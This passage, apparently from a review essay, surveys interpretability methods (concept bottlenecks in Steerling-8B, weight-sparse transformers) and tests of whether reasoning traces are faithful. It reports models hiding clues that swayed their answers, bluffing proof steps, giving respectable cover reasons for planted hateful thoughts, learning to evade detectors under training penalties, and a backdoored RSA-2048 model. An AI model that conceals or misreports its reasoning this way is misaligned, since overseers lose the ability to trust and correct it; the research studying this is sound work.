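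The stakes are higher when the measure comes from the tools researchers use to look inside a model. Xu proposed penalising each component according to how little people understand it, and thought this might eventually produce a fully interpretable model. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes a related programme that uses interpretability during training to guide what models learn. An early example is reducing hallucinations.

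Critics in the online discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* call this "The Most Forbidden Technique". They argue that if developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought, the model may learn to have the same thought in a form the detector misses. The same worry applies to penalties on reasoning traces. One participant suggested that Goodfire's approach might be different because it appears to split each training update into meaningful components and choose which to apply. Another replied that this helps only if people can interpret all the components correctly, since otherwise the training pressure shifts to the ones they don't understand.

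A third participant doubted that every way of connecting interpretability tools to rewards must fail. Human compassion seems to depend on a reward that responds to what people believe about a friend's happiness, even when the friend is far away, and it does not usually wear off with age. This is only an analogy, and the participant agreed that some connections would make matters worse. Until someone can predict which ones, developers who train on one tool would be wise to keep another out of training to check whether the first still works.

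## Models built to be readable

Developers can choose a design that people can read from the start, instead of applying a penalty to an opaque network and then checking whether it became clearer. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. A doctor would not know which patients the explanation was wrong about, a problem that Flint also raised about tree regularisation.

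Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate. One of her examples was a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use. Anyone can check rules like these, and a doctor reading a similar list for pneumonia would have noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

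But Rudin's claim about accuracy concerned data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of offences. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and nobody can write a short list of rules for continuing a sentence, so the usual objection is that readable models cannot match deep networks on images and language. For images, Rudin could point to networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures, but language looked harder.

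### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named concepts through which a model's prediction must pass. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the current form in 2020. One function turns the input x into a list of concept values c, and another turns those values into the answer y without seeing the input:

x → c → y

Training needs examples with both the right concepts and the right answer, and it penalises errors in either.

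Suppose such a model grades arthritis from X-rays of the knee, using two concepts and this formula:

severity = 2 × bone spurs + 3 × narrowing of the joint

If the model gives an X-ray 0.9 for spurs and 0.2 for narrowing, the predicted severity is 2.4. A doctor who sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image can set that value to 0, which lowers the predicted severity to 0.6. An ordinary image classifier can't be corrected this way because it has no number meant to represent bone spurs.

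The correction only makes sense if the number represents spurs and nothing else. Leakage, which Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021, occurs when a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The model might set it to 0.9 for articles about men's matches and 0.8 for articles about women's. Both values correctly indicate sport, but the second function can use the difference between them to infer gender. Changing the value still changes the answer exactly as the formula predicts, so checking the arithmetic would not expose the problem.

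Xu had seen the same difficulty in MuZero's value net. Koh's team partly remedied it by training the second function on the true labels, which are either 0 or 1 and so can't carry extra information. But the answer can then depend only on the listed concepts, and no list covers everything that goes into choosing a word, so a language model also needs some way to represent what the list omits.

### Steerling-8B

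Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built a language model around a bottleneck of this kind. No existing list of concepts was broad enough, so they made their own. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, software grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and the same model named the groups and merged near-duplicates. The result was a list of 33,732 concepts. Nearly all are topics, but about 80 describe tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups and 8 are relevant to alignment. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

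The result, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights. It learns by filling in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one, and it writes in blocks of 64 words or pieces of words, filling each block in any order. Most of it is an ordinary Transformer, which produces a list of numbers, h, for each position in the text. An ordinary model would turn h straight into a score for every possible word. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

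h = named concepts + discovered concepts + leftover

Every concept has its own direction, a list of numbers as long as h. The named part multiplies each concept's direction by how active the concept is and adds up the results. The discovered part does the same for about 100,000 other concepts, which the model learns during training without labels. The leftover is the rest of h. The final model uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts at each position.

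The last step is linear, so the score for any word splits up in the same way. With made-up numbers, the score for "goal" might look like this:

| Part of h | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| "Football" (activity 0.9 × effect 4) | 3.6 |
| "Business planning" (activity 0.2 × effect 3) | 0.6 |
| Discovered concepts | −0.7 |
| Leftover | 0.5 |
| Total | 4.0 |

Removing the "football" term would lower the score to 0.4. Here the effect can be calculated by addition, whereas an explanation tool applied to an ordinary model would have to estimate it.

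Training rewards the model for predicting hidden words and for activating the labelled concepts. It also encourages the discovered concepts to reproduce what the named ones miss, and discourages overlap in the information the two groups carry. Training randomly removes some of the leftover so that the model doesn't rely on it.

Early in training, the true labels replaced the model's own concept values to prevent leakage. Later they did so about half the time, and by the end they no longer did. In that last stage, training the model to predict words well could add extra information to a concept's value, and only the concept penalty discouraged this.

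### What happened with size

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the bottleneck hurts performance more as models grow. They trained many small models with and without it, across a thousandfold range of computing power, including both ordinary next-word models and models that fill in hidden words. The bottleneck only slightly changed how quickly loss fell as computing power increased, and the change did not hurt larger models more. The researchers describe the penalty as a small, fixed offset.

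The comparison puts the smallest models at a large disadvantage because the concept list stays the same size in every model. The bottleneck makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights but only about 4% of Steerling-8B, which makes the improvement at larger sizes look steeper. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this. A formula that allowed for it predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

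They also tracked four measures of readability: how well the model detects the labelled concepts, how little the named and discovered concepts overlap, how much of each score comes from concepts rather than the leftover, and whether the words a concept favours match its name. All four improved with computing power for both kinds of model. Model size helped most with detection and overlap, and more training text helped most with the match between words and names.

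More training does not always make a model more readable. During Steerling-8B's training, the match between words and names peaked in the first third and then declined, and the overlap between named and discovered concepts rose sharply in the final third. A later stage of training reduced the overlap score from 1.91 to 1.55, but teaching the model to follow instructions raised it to 2.86. If the discovered concepts duplicate the named ones, a reader who looks only at the named ones will misjudge how much a topic matters to the output.

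### Does a labelled concept drive the output?

People recognised many of the concepts. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of passages with a given label, but not the label. They judged 55% of the lists they rated to form a recognisable concept, 27% to be borderline and 17% to be incoherent. In a second round, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other annotators had written. Names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or less.

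This is good evidence that the names suit the labelled passages, but it is not evidence about Steerling-8B, because the words came from the training text. It also doesn't show whether users of such a model form a correct picture of it. In the check on the model itself, another language model rated how well each sampled concept's name matched the words that the concept's direction favoured most. The average rating after the final stage of training was 3.81 out of 5, where 3 meant a partial match with many unrelated words and 4 meant a good match with a few unrelated words.

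A named concept may therefore be part of the calculation without meaning what its name suggests. Guide Labs' strongest claim, that the contributions add up exactly, does not show that the names are accurate. The leftover is defined as whatever the concepts do not account for, so the three parts would still add up to h if someone shuffled all the names.

A better measure is how much of each score comes from the concepts. Madsen and colleagues calculated

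concept share = (|named| + |discovered|) / (|named| + |discovered| + |leftover|)

and found an average of 0.876 before instruction training and 0.893 after it. The "goal" example has a share of (4.2 + 0.7)/(4.2 + 0.7 + 0.5), or about 0.91. But the share would be the same if the named concepts contributed −0.7 and the discovered ones 4.2, although the concepts with names fixed in advance would then be pulling against the word. The measure can't distinguish these cases, so a high share doesn't mean that the labelled concepts are doing most of the work.

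A more direct test is to change a concept and watch what the model writes. If a direction stands for football, adding it to the model's internal activity should produce text about football. Madsen and colleagues tried this near the end of the main training run with 72 randomly chosen concepts. About a third never became active however strongly the researchers pushed them, which the team associated with less common concepts. On a scale from 0 to 2, the steered text averaged 1.07 for presence of the concept and 0.97 for quality. Asking for the concept in the prompt gave 0.91 and 1.59, which was better overall.

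The researchers then trained the model to respond to steering, by rewarding it for activating the added concept and for choosing words associated with it. The scores rose to 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality. This training makes steering more useful for controlling the model, but less useful for testing what a concept's direction normally does. If a model has been trained to write about football whenever someone adds the football direction, the fact that it does so is little evidence of what that direction does without steering.

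The objection is therefore partly right. The model does use the labelled concepts, and anyone can calculate the immediate effect of changing one. But it is still uncertain how completely a name describes its concept, and how often unnamed parts of the model carry the same information. Removing a concept and checking whether the model can still convey the topic without it would be a good test of both.

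### Networks made mostly of zeros

A bottleneck makes the last step readable but doesn't make the Transformer before it any easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the whole network easier to read. They trained small language models on Python code while keeping most of the weights at exactly zero.

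In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and training can spread one concept over many neurons while each neuron serves many concepts. Limiting each neuron to a few connections leaves less room for this. After each training step updated all the weights, the researchers kept only the largest in each layer and set the rest to zero. If a layer had weights of 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.02 and could keep two, it would become 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. A weight set to zero could return if a later update made it large enough. The share of weights kept fell gradually over the first half of training, reaching about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

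The surviving connections still number in the millions in larger models, so the researchers looked for the part of the network that does a particular job. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code. Their pruning method works as follows:

1. Give every node (a neuron or one channel of internal activity) a switch.
2. When a switch is off, freeze the node at its average activity over the training text.
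3. Adjust the switches by gradient descent to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on.
4. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a chosen loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86%.

The nodes that remain and the non-zero weights between them are the circuit for that task. On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in an ordinary model with a similar loss on its training text. Deleting only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

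### Closing a quotation mark

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, is small enough to trace in full. Python lets programmers put text in single or double quotation marks, as long as the opening and closing marks match. The model uses the circuit to keep track of which kind opened the text.

Near the start of the network, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records which kind was used.

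Later, an attention head carries this record to the place where the quotation has to end. Each earlier word or symbol has a key, which determines how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the information to copy. Here the detector neuron supplies the key and the other neuron the value. Suppose the opening mark has a match score of 5, nine other items have a score of 0, and attention is proportional to e raised to the score. The opening mark then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94% of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about +0.94 or −0.94. A positive output makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative one with a single mark.

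The same four components (the two neurons, the key and the value) have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues hoped that with so few connections, people might one day find such circuits by reading the network directly, without choosing a task first. That looked much harder for their other examples. The components of a circuit for counting nested brackets had 283 connections, and a further 1,217 belonged to parts that the researchers left out of their description.

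### Do the pruned circuits describe the model?

Drori (2026) replicated the approach with models trained on simple stories, and argued in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that pruning can produce a small circuit that misrepresents the model.

Pruning searches for any small set of nodes that gets the task right, which may not be the set the full model relies on. Suppose the model normally combines two signals, A and B, but A alone is enough for the task's examples once B is frozen at its average. Pruning will discard B because a smaller circuit scores better, and the resulting diagram will show a model that uses only A. Gao and colleagues also searched thoroughly, running 256 rounds of pruning for each combination of model and task to find good settings. They then adjusted the finished circuit's outputs to make its probabilities more accurate, but were unsure whether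 this adjustment was justified.

Freezing nodes at their average activity is a fairly lenient test. A stricter test, called causal scrubbing, replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's activity with its activity on some other text. If the node really is irrelevant, the model's answer should not change. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass and accept that their circuits are not fully faithful by that standard, though they thought the loss from using averages was modest. The damage from deleting a circuit shows that its nodes are important, but not that they do what the diagram suggests.

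The bracket circuit is a better reply to Drori because it led to predictions about the full model. The model has to close a simple list with one bracket and a nested list with two. The circuit implies that the model measures depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. With two opening brackets among ten items, the average is 0.2, and with one it is 0.1. If the cut-off is 0.15, the model gets both right. But a nested list of 20 items has an average of 0.1, so the model should mistake it for a simple one.

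As predicted, the full, unpruned model began to close nested lists with a single bracket when Gao and colleagues made the lists longer. They also caused the opposite error by adding a comment with an unmatched opening bracket before a simple list. Ordinary models of similar ability had the same weakness with long lists. Predicting surprising errors on new inputs is strong evidence of understanding, at least for this circuit. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, and they chose those because they looked simple, so Drori's criticism could still apply to many of the others.

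### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without pruning or choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time and looked for where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

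To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If L is the model's loss, they calculated

recovery = 1 − (L with the weight only where the rule applies − normal L) / (L without the weight − normal L)

They also calculated the inverse, which is the recovery when the weight is present only where the rule does not apply. A good rule has high recovery and a low inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. Restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.00004, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply leaves an increase of 0.00038, so the inverse is 0.05. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which is 0.9 in this example. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75. To exclude empty and overly broad rules, each rule must apply somewhere but to no more than half of the text.

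They applied this to OpenAI's sparse model, to Drori's sparse and ordinary models, and to Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. The table gives the percentage of sampled non-zero weights that passed. In the strictest column, a weight counts as passing only if its average score over ten new text samples passes reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
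| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, ordinary | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract's figure of 12 to 31% for sparse models does not match the strict results. The advantage of sparse models grew as the test became harder. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss passed the strict test. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to about 30 points but did not change the order of the models, so the comparison is more trustworthy than any single figure.

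One neuron in OpenAI's model seemed to detect numbers in general, but its nine incoming weights had more specific roles that a single label for the neuron would leave out. Some mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones.

The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. They also cover only nearby words, so some weights may fail because no rule of this kind can describe them. The quotation circuit, for example, depends on a mark that may be far back in the text. Removing weights one at a time can also make a weight look unimportant when another would compensate for its loss.

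Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count zero weights as explained, so they conclude that people can explain the great majority of the weights in these sparse models. In a model with 99% zeros, explaining 15% of the remaining weights would bring the total to 99.15%. But the zeros have no effect, and 85% of the nonzero weights would still lack a reliable description.

### The price of each design

Steerling-8B loses far less performance. It averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, against 57.8% for six open models of similar size released between 2023 and 2025. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which could account for much of the gap. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B scored 33.6% on six tests, against an average of 45.4% for five comparable models. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the bottleneck, because the models also differ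 in their data and training methods.

In one of its smaller experiments, Guide Labs tried removing the leftover, so that every prediction had to come entirely from named or discovered concepts. Performance fell enough that the researchers put it back. At least in this design, the last step toward transparency wasn't worth the lost performance, even though the discovered concepts could already hold information that nobody had named.

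Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the non-zero weights in a sparse model are too scattered to form such blocks. On one widely used chip, the circuits designed for solid blocks can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but the researchers think that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

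They did find that adding more weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed made models more capable and easier to read. But they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing readability. They therefore see sparse models mainly as objects of study, perhaps up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation layer between them. Changing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark then changed which mark the ordinary model chose. This method might let researchers study a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, in a model people use, though the evidence so far comes from two simple coding tasks.

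The objection to Rudin therefore still holds for language, in a weaker form. Steerling-8B shows that a model can have readable parts and still be reasonably capable, but it falls well short of what she wanted for high-stakes decisions. A reader can learn that "football" raised the score for "goal" but not why the model classified the passage as being about football. That classification happens in the Transformer, which contains about 96% of the weights. Sparse models are closer to her standard because every connection can be inspected, but people have explained only a few of their circuits and a minority of their working weights.

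Neither design would reliably expose Hubinger's RSA-2048 model. In Steerling-8B, the Transformer could recognise the secret factors and then produce harmful text through ordinary concepts. In a sparse model, pruning on normal tasks would remove the nodes that check for the factors, because they play no part in those tasks. Someone who understood every working weight might still find those nodes, but so far that level of understanding is possible only for models much too small to be dangerous.

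## Testing reasoning traces with hints and edits

Reasoning traces need no special architecture, and even the most capable models write them. But it is hard to know how the text relates to the answer that follows it.

The trace could be part of the computation, with later steps using the results of earlier ones. It could also be post-hoc reasoning, a justification for an answer the model had already reached. Or it could be a mixture of the two. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes traces in which the reasoning is real but information missing from the trace influences some of the model's choices. For example, a model might recheck its arithmetic only when the result disagrees with an answer the user suggested.

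If the model uses the trace to reach its answer, damaging the trace should change the answer. If the trace only justifies an answer the model reached without it, the answer should stay the same when someone cuts the trace short or inserts a mistake. If both are partly true, damaging the trace should change the answer, but so should changing something in the prompt that the trace leaves out. Researchers therefore need to test changes to both the prompt and the trace.

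### The hint test

The usual way to alter the prompt is to add a clue:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a clue that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those traces mention relying on the clue.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, switches to the hinted option on 40 of them, and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 traces. Its rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them. Some of the 40 switches may also be unrelated to the hint, since models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked twice. If 8 switches would have happened anyway, and none of those traces mentions the hint, the fairer rate is 10/32, or about 31%.

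Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models often picked that position for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the models never mentioned the pattern and wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that this result rules out a simple model in which the question produces the trace and the trace alone produces the answer, but the trace could still partly determine the answer.

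In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of clue on two reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write a long trace before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue in 25% of the cases where it had an effect, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left the clue out were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. These low rates may still be an improvement on older kinds of model. Barez and colleagues cite a separate test in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned clues 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to write long traces.

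### Twelve open models

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models from nine developers, all with public weights. He used 498 exam and graduate science questions and the same six kinds of clue, but worded the clues more explicitly. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and mentioned relying on the clue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at 84.9% and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B at 68.3%. Size explained very little of this variation. For example, two models with 32 billion weights had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

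Those figures come from one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each trace depended on the clue. Young also used a second method that searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods disagreed most about clues that apply social pressure. (The table omits the sixth clue, a pattern in the order of the options, which rarely changed an answer.)

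| Clue | Single judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from a stolen key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A trace might include a professor's preference for B, followed by a page of chemistry and the conclusion that B is right. The phrase search counts that as a mention, while the judge has to decide whether the chemistry or the professor determined the answer. Young's results contradict his claim that the rankings are stable under both methods. Switching from the judge to the phrase search moves Qwen3.5-27B from seventh to first, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from third to ninth, and the professor clue from second-worst to best. It seems safe to conclude that models often leave out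 clues that affected them, but not that any particular model or clue is the worst.

People who read only a model's final answer miss most mentions of the clue. In a rough keyword count, mentions appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the traces and none of the final answers. Young calls this gap suppression, though a short final answer leaves out most of the trace anyway.

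### Ordinary questions

Few real prompts contain a stolen answer key, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem without planting hints. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one correct answer is yes and the other is no.

When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs. It sensibly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. When the two places were swapped in the question, the model wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those traces, it dropped the hemisphere argument and argued instead that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

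The researchers asked each question ten times and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to favour yes or no across similar questions, and to do worse on the version whose correct answer went against that preference. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short allowance for reasoning, on 0.04%.

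An innocent explanation is that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. This can't explain the pairs where only the argument changed, but those were just 18% of flagged pairs in the typical model. In about half, only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues think these changes were too convenient to be chance, which is plausible but harder to establish. The lowest rates mean little on their own, because they estimate that about 2% of their question pairs are still ambiguous.

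They also found bluffing in mathematics. Asked for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works. In its trace, the model tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every larger n. In a fresh conversation, the same model judged that step invalid. Unlike a missing clue, this fault is visible to anyone who checks the argument. The researchers conclude that traces are better for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

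### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

The second kind of test changes the trace and leaves the prompt alone. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard set of these tests, using a model with 175 billion weights and eight multiple-choice tasks.

**Cutting the trace short.** Researchers stopped the trace after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence of five, the other four did not change that answer.

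**Inserting a mistake.** In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so the answer was 0.3 × 0.24 = 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue. It then calculated 6%, evidently using the false number. That was not an option, and the model chose 4.67%.

A second model paraphrased the trace without seeing the question. If the first model's choice of words had encoded useful hidden information, accuracy should have fallen.

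One test replaced the reasoning with dots of the same length. If the model only needed more time to compute, the dots should have helped as much as the reasoning.

Rewording the trace barely changed accuracy, and filler dots did not improve it, though Barez and colleagues cite later work in which such filler did help, particularly after special training. The effects of the first two edits varied widely between tasks. The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or altered the trace.

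| Task | Cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without and with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| Logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| Mixed exam questions | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68%, 71% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

The model relied on its trace for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer anyway. In the logic task, the trace often determined the answer without making it more accurate. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-weight model more often than those of the larger model. Lanham and colleagues interpret this as evidence that larger models' reasoning is less faithful. It could equally mean that the larger model had less need to write out its reasoning, and the researchers note that post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate.

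*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) applied these edits to two models that answer questions about sound. Their answers stayed the same after rewording but often changed after cuts, mistakes and filler, and the paper rates both models as highly faithful. That rating is generous because none of these edits could reveal a factor that the trace had left out.

Editing a reasoning trace can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate how much the model relies on it. Barez and colleagues point out that an edited trace may be text the model would never have written, so the answer may change because the edit confused the model, not because the model relies on the trace. A model may also have several ways to reach the same answer, so removing a step it normally uses may not change the answer.

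### Writing on after the answer is settled

Cutting a trace short shows when the answer stops changing. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, estimated the same moment from the model's internal activity. At each step of a trace, they converted this activity into word probabilities and treated the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3. They then checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet.

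Suppose a trace has ten steps, and the model commits at step 4 but first writes the answer at step 9. The two measures agree on steps 1 to 3 and on steps 9 and 10, so the score is 50%. Across nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems, the average score was 61.9%. Of the mismatches detected, 58% were steps written after the commitment signal had stopped changing. Replacing the text of such steps changed final accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is within the range of chance.

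This is good evidence that much of what these models write has no effect on the answer, but weaker evidence that the text is false. People who write proofs often know the conclusion before they write the steps, and a model that states its answer only in the last line will score badly on timing even if its steps are sound. The low threshold also matters, because a model that gives an answer a probability of 0.3 may still have good reason to check it. Li and colleagues use "confabulated" only as a label for the timing pattern and acknowledge that the steps may contribute to the answer in ways their measure does not detect.

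### Planting a thought

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted whole thoughts into models' reasoning traces and then asked the models to explain their answers. They used 50 requests for lists in which the models almost always included one particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. At the start of the trace, they inserted a decision to leave that item out, with a reason that was either hateful (Einstein was human, and the model hates humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups have misused his name).

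Planting the hateful reason in the trace cut the share of lists that included the expected item from over 99% to 26% for DeepSeek-R1 and to about 8% for two Qwen models. The traces therefore affected the answers, at least when they contained a blunt instruction. But when the researchers asked why the item was missing, DeepSeek-R1 gave the planted reason only 5.1% of the time, Qwen3-235B 17.9% and Qwen3-8B 1.0%. Otherwise the models usually gave a more respectable reason, such as wanting to cover more fields of science. They disclosed the planted reason more often when it was the plausible one (35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%, respectively).

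These disclosure rates seem to include every list that followed a planted thought, even though DeepSeek-R1 had kept the item in 26% to 44% of them. Asking why it had left out Einstein made no sense in those cases, so its true rates are probably somewhat higher. The result also concerns what models say about their reasoning afterwards, not the original traces, where the hateful thought was written out.

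### One model, many rates

Researchers have put DeepSeek-R1 through most of these tests, and its results show why a single "faithfulness rate" is misleading.

| Test | What researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original six clues | Traces that mention the clue | Answers that switched | 39% |
| More explicit clues, single judge | Traces that depend on the clue | Answers that switched | 74.8% |
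| More explicit clues, phrase search | Traces that mention the clue | Answers that switched | 94.8% |
| Reversed questions | Pairs with contradictory answers | All pairs | 0.37% |
| Planted hateful thought | Explanations that disclose it | Follow-up questions | 5.1% |
| Planted plausible thought | Explanations that disclose it | Follow-up questions | 35.3% |

The first three rows describe the same kind of test, yet the rate more than doubles depending on the wording of the clues, the judge and possibly the version of the model. The 0.37% for reversed questions can't be compared with the 39%, even after subtracting it from 100%, because most of those question pairs gave the model nothing to conceal, while the hint test counts only cases where a clue had apparently changed the answer. Edit tests measure how far the answer depends on the reasoning text. A model could pass them perfectly without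 ever mentioning a clue, as the mixture account predicts.

The tests may even flag different questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when a model's initial belief about the answer was weak, while models gave the same answer with and without a trace mostly when that belief was strong. Researchers who use one measure as a stand-in for the other may therefore examine the wrong questions.

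### Does silence about an easy clue matter?

A model can follow the advice "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the advice to appear in its trace. This is the main objection to the hint test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then made the hints harder. It used mathematics problems that the models could not solve unaided, with whole-number answers that were hard to guess. One hint was an email about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8. The original length plus 4 gave the answer, 15.

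METR scored the traces for strict faithfulness, which requires a trace to acknowledge the clue, and relaxed faithfulness, which also accepts a trace that shows every major step from the clue to the answer. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a trace that works through 16 and then 23 but attributes the numbers to a dream passes only the relaxed test. Models were unreliable on the strict test even with complex clues, but METR found only three plausible failures of the relaxed test in 21,272 traces where the model had to write out its reasoning to use the clue. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* similarly reports that models sometimes followed simple hints silently but reasoned openly about complex ones.

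METR also tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could detect a clue's influence from the problem, the trace and the answer, without seeing the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the traces that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that had not. It did about as well on the easiest clues, which the traces often failed to acknowledge. These figures are impressive, but less so if few traces use a clue. If 100 traces in 10,000 do, o3 would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so only about a fifth of the flagged traces would have used a clue.

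Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues, so METR wrote an unusual prompt that pushed models to use them. The prompt may also have made models more likely to mention the clues, which would make their traces look more reliable. METR also tried prompts designed to make models hide their reasoning, and the results held up when models were under modest pressure to do so.

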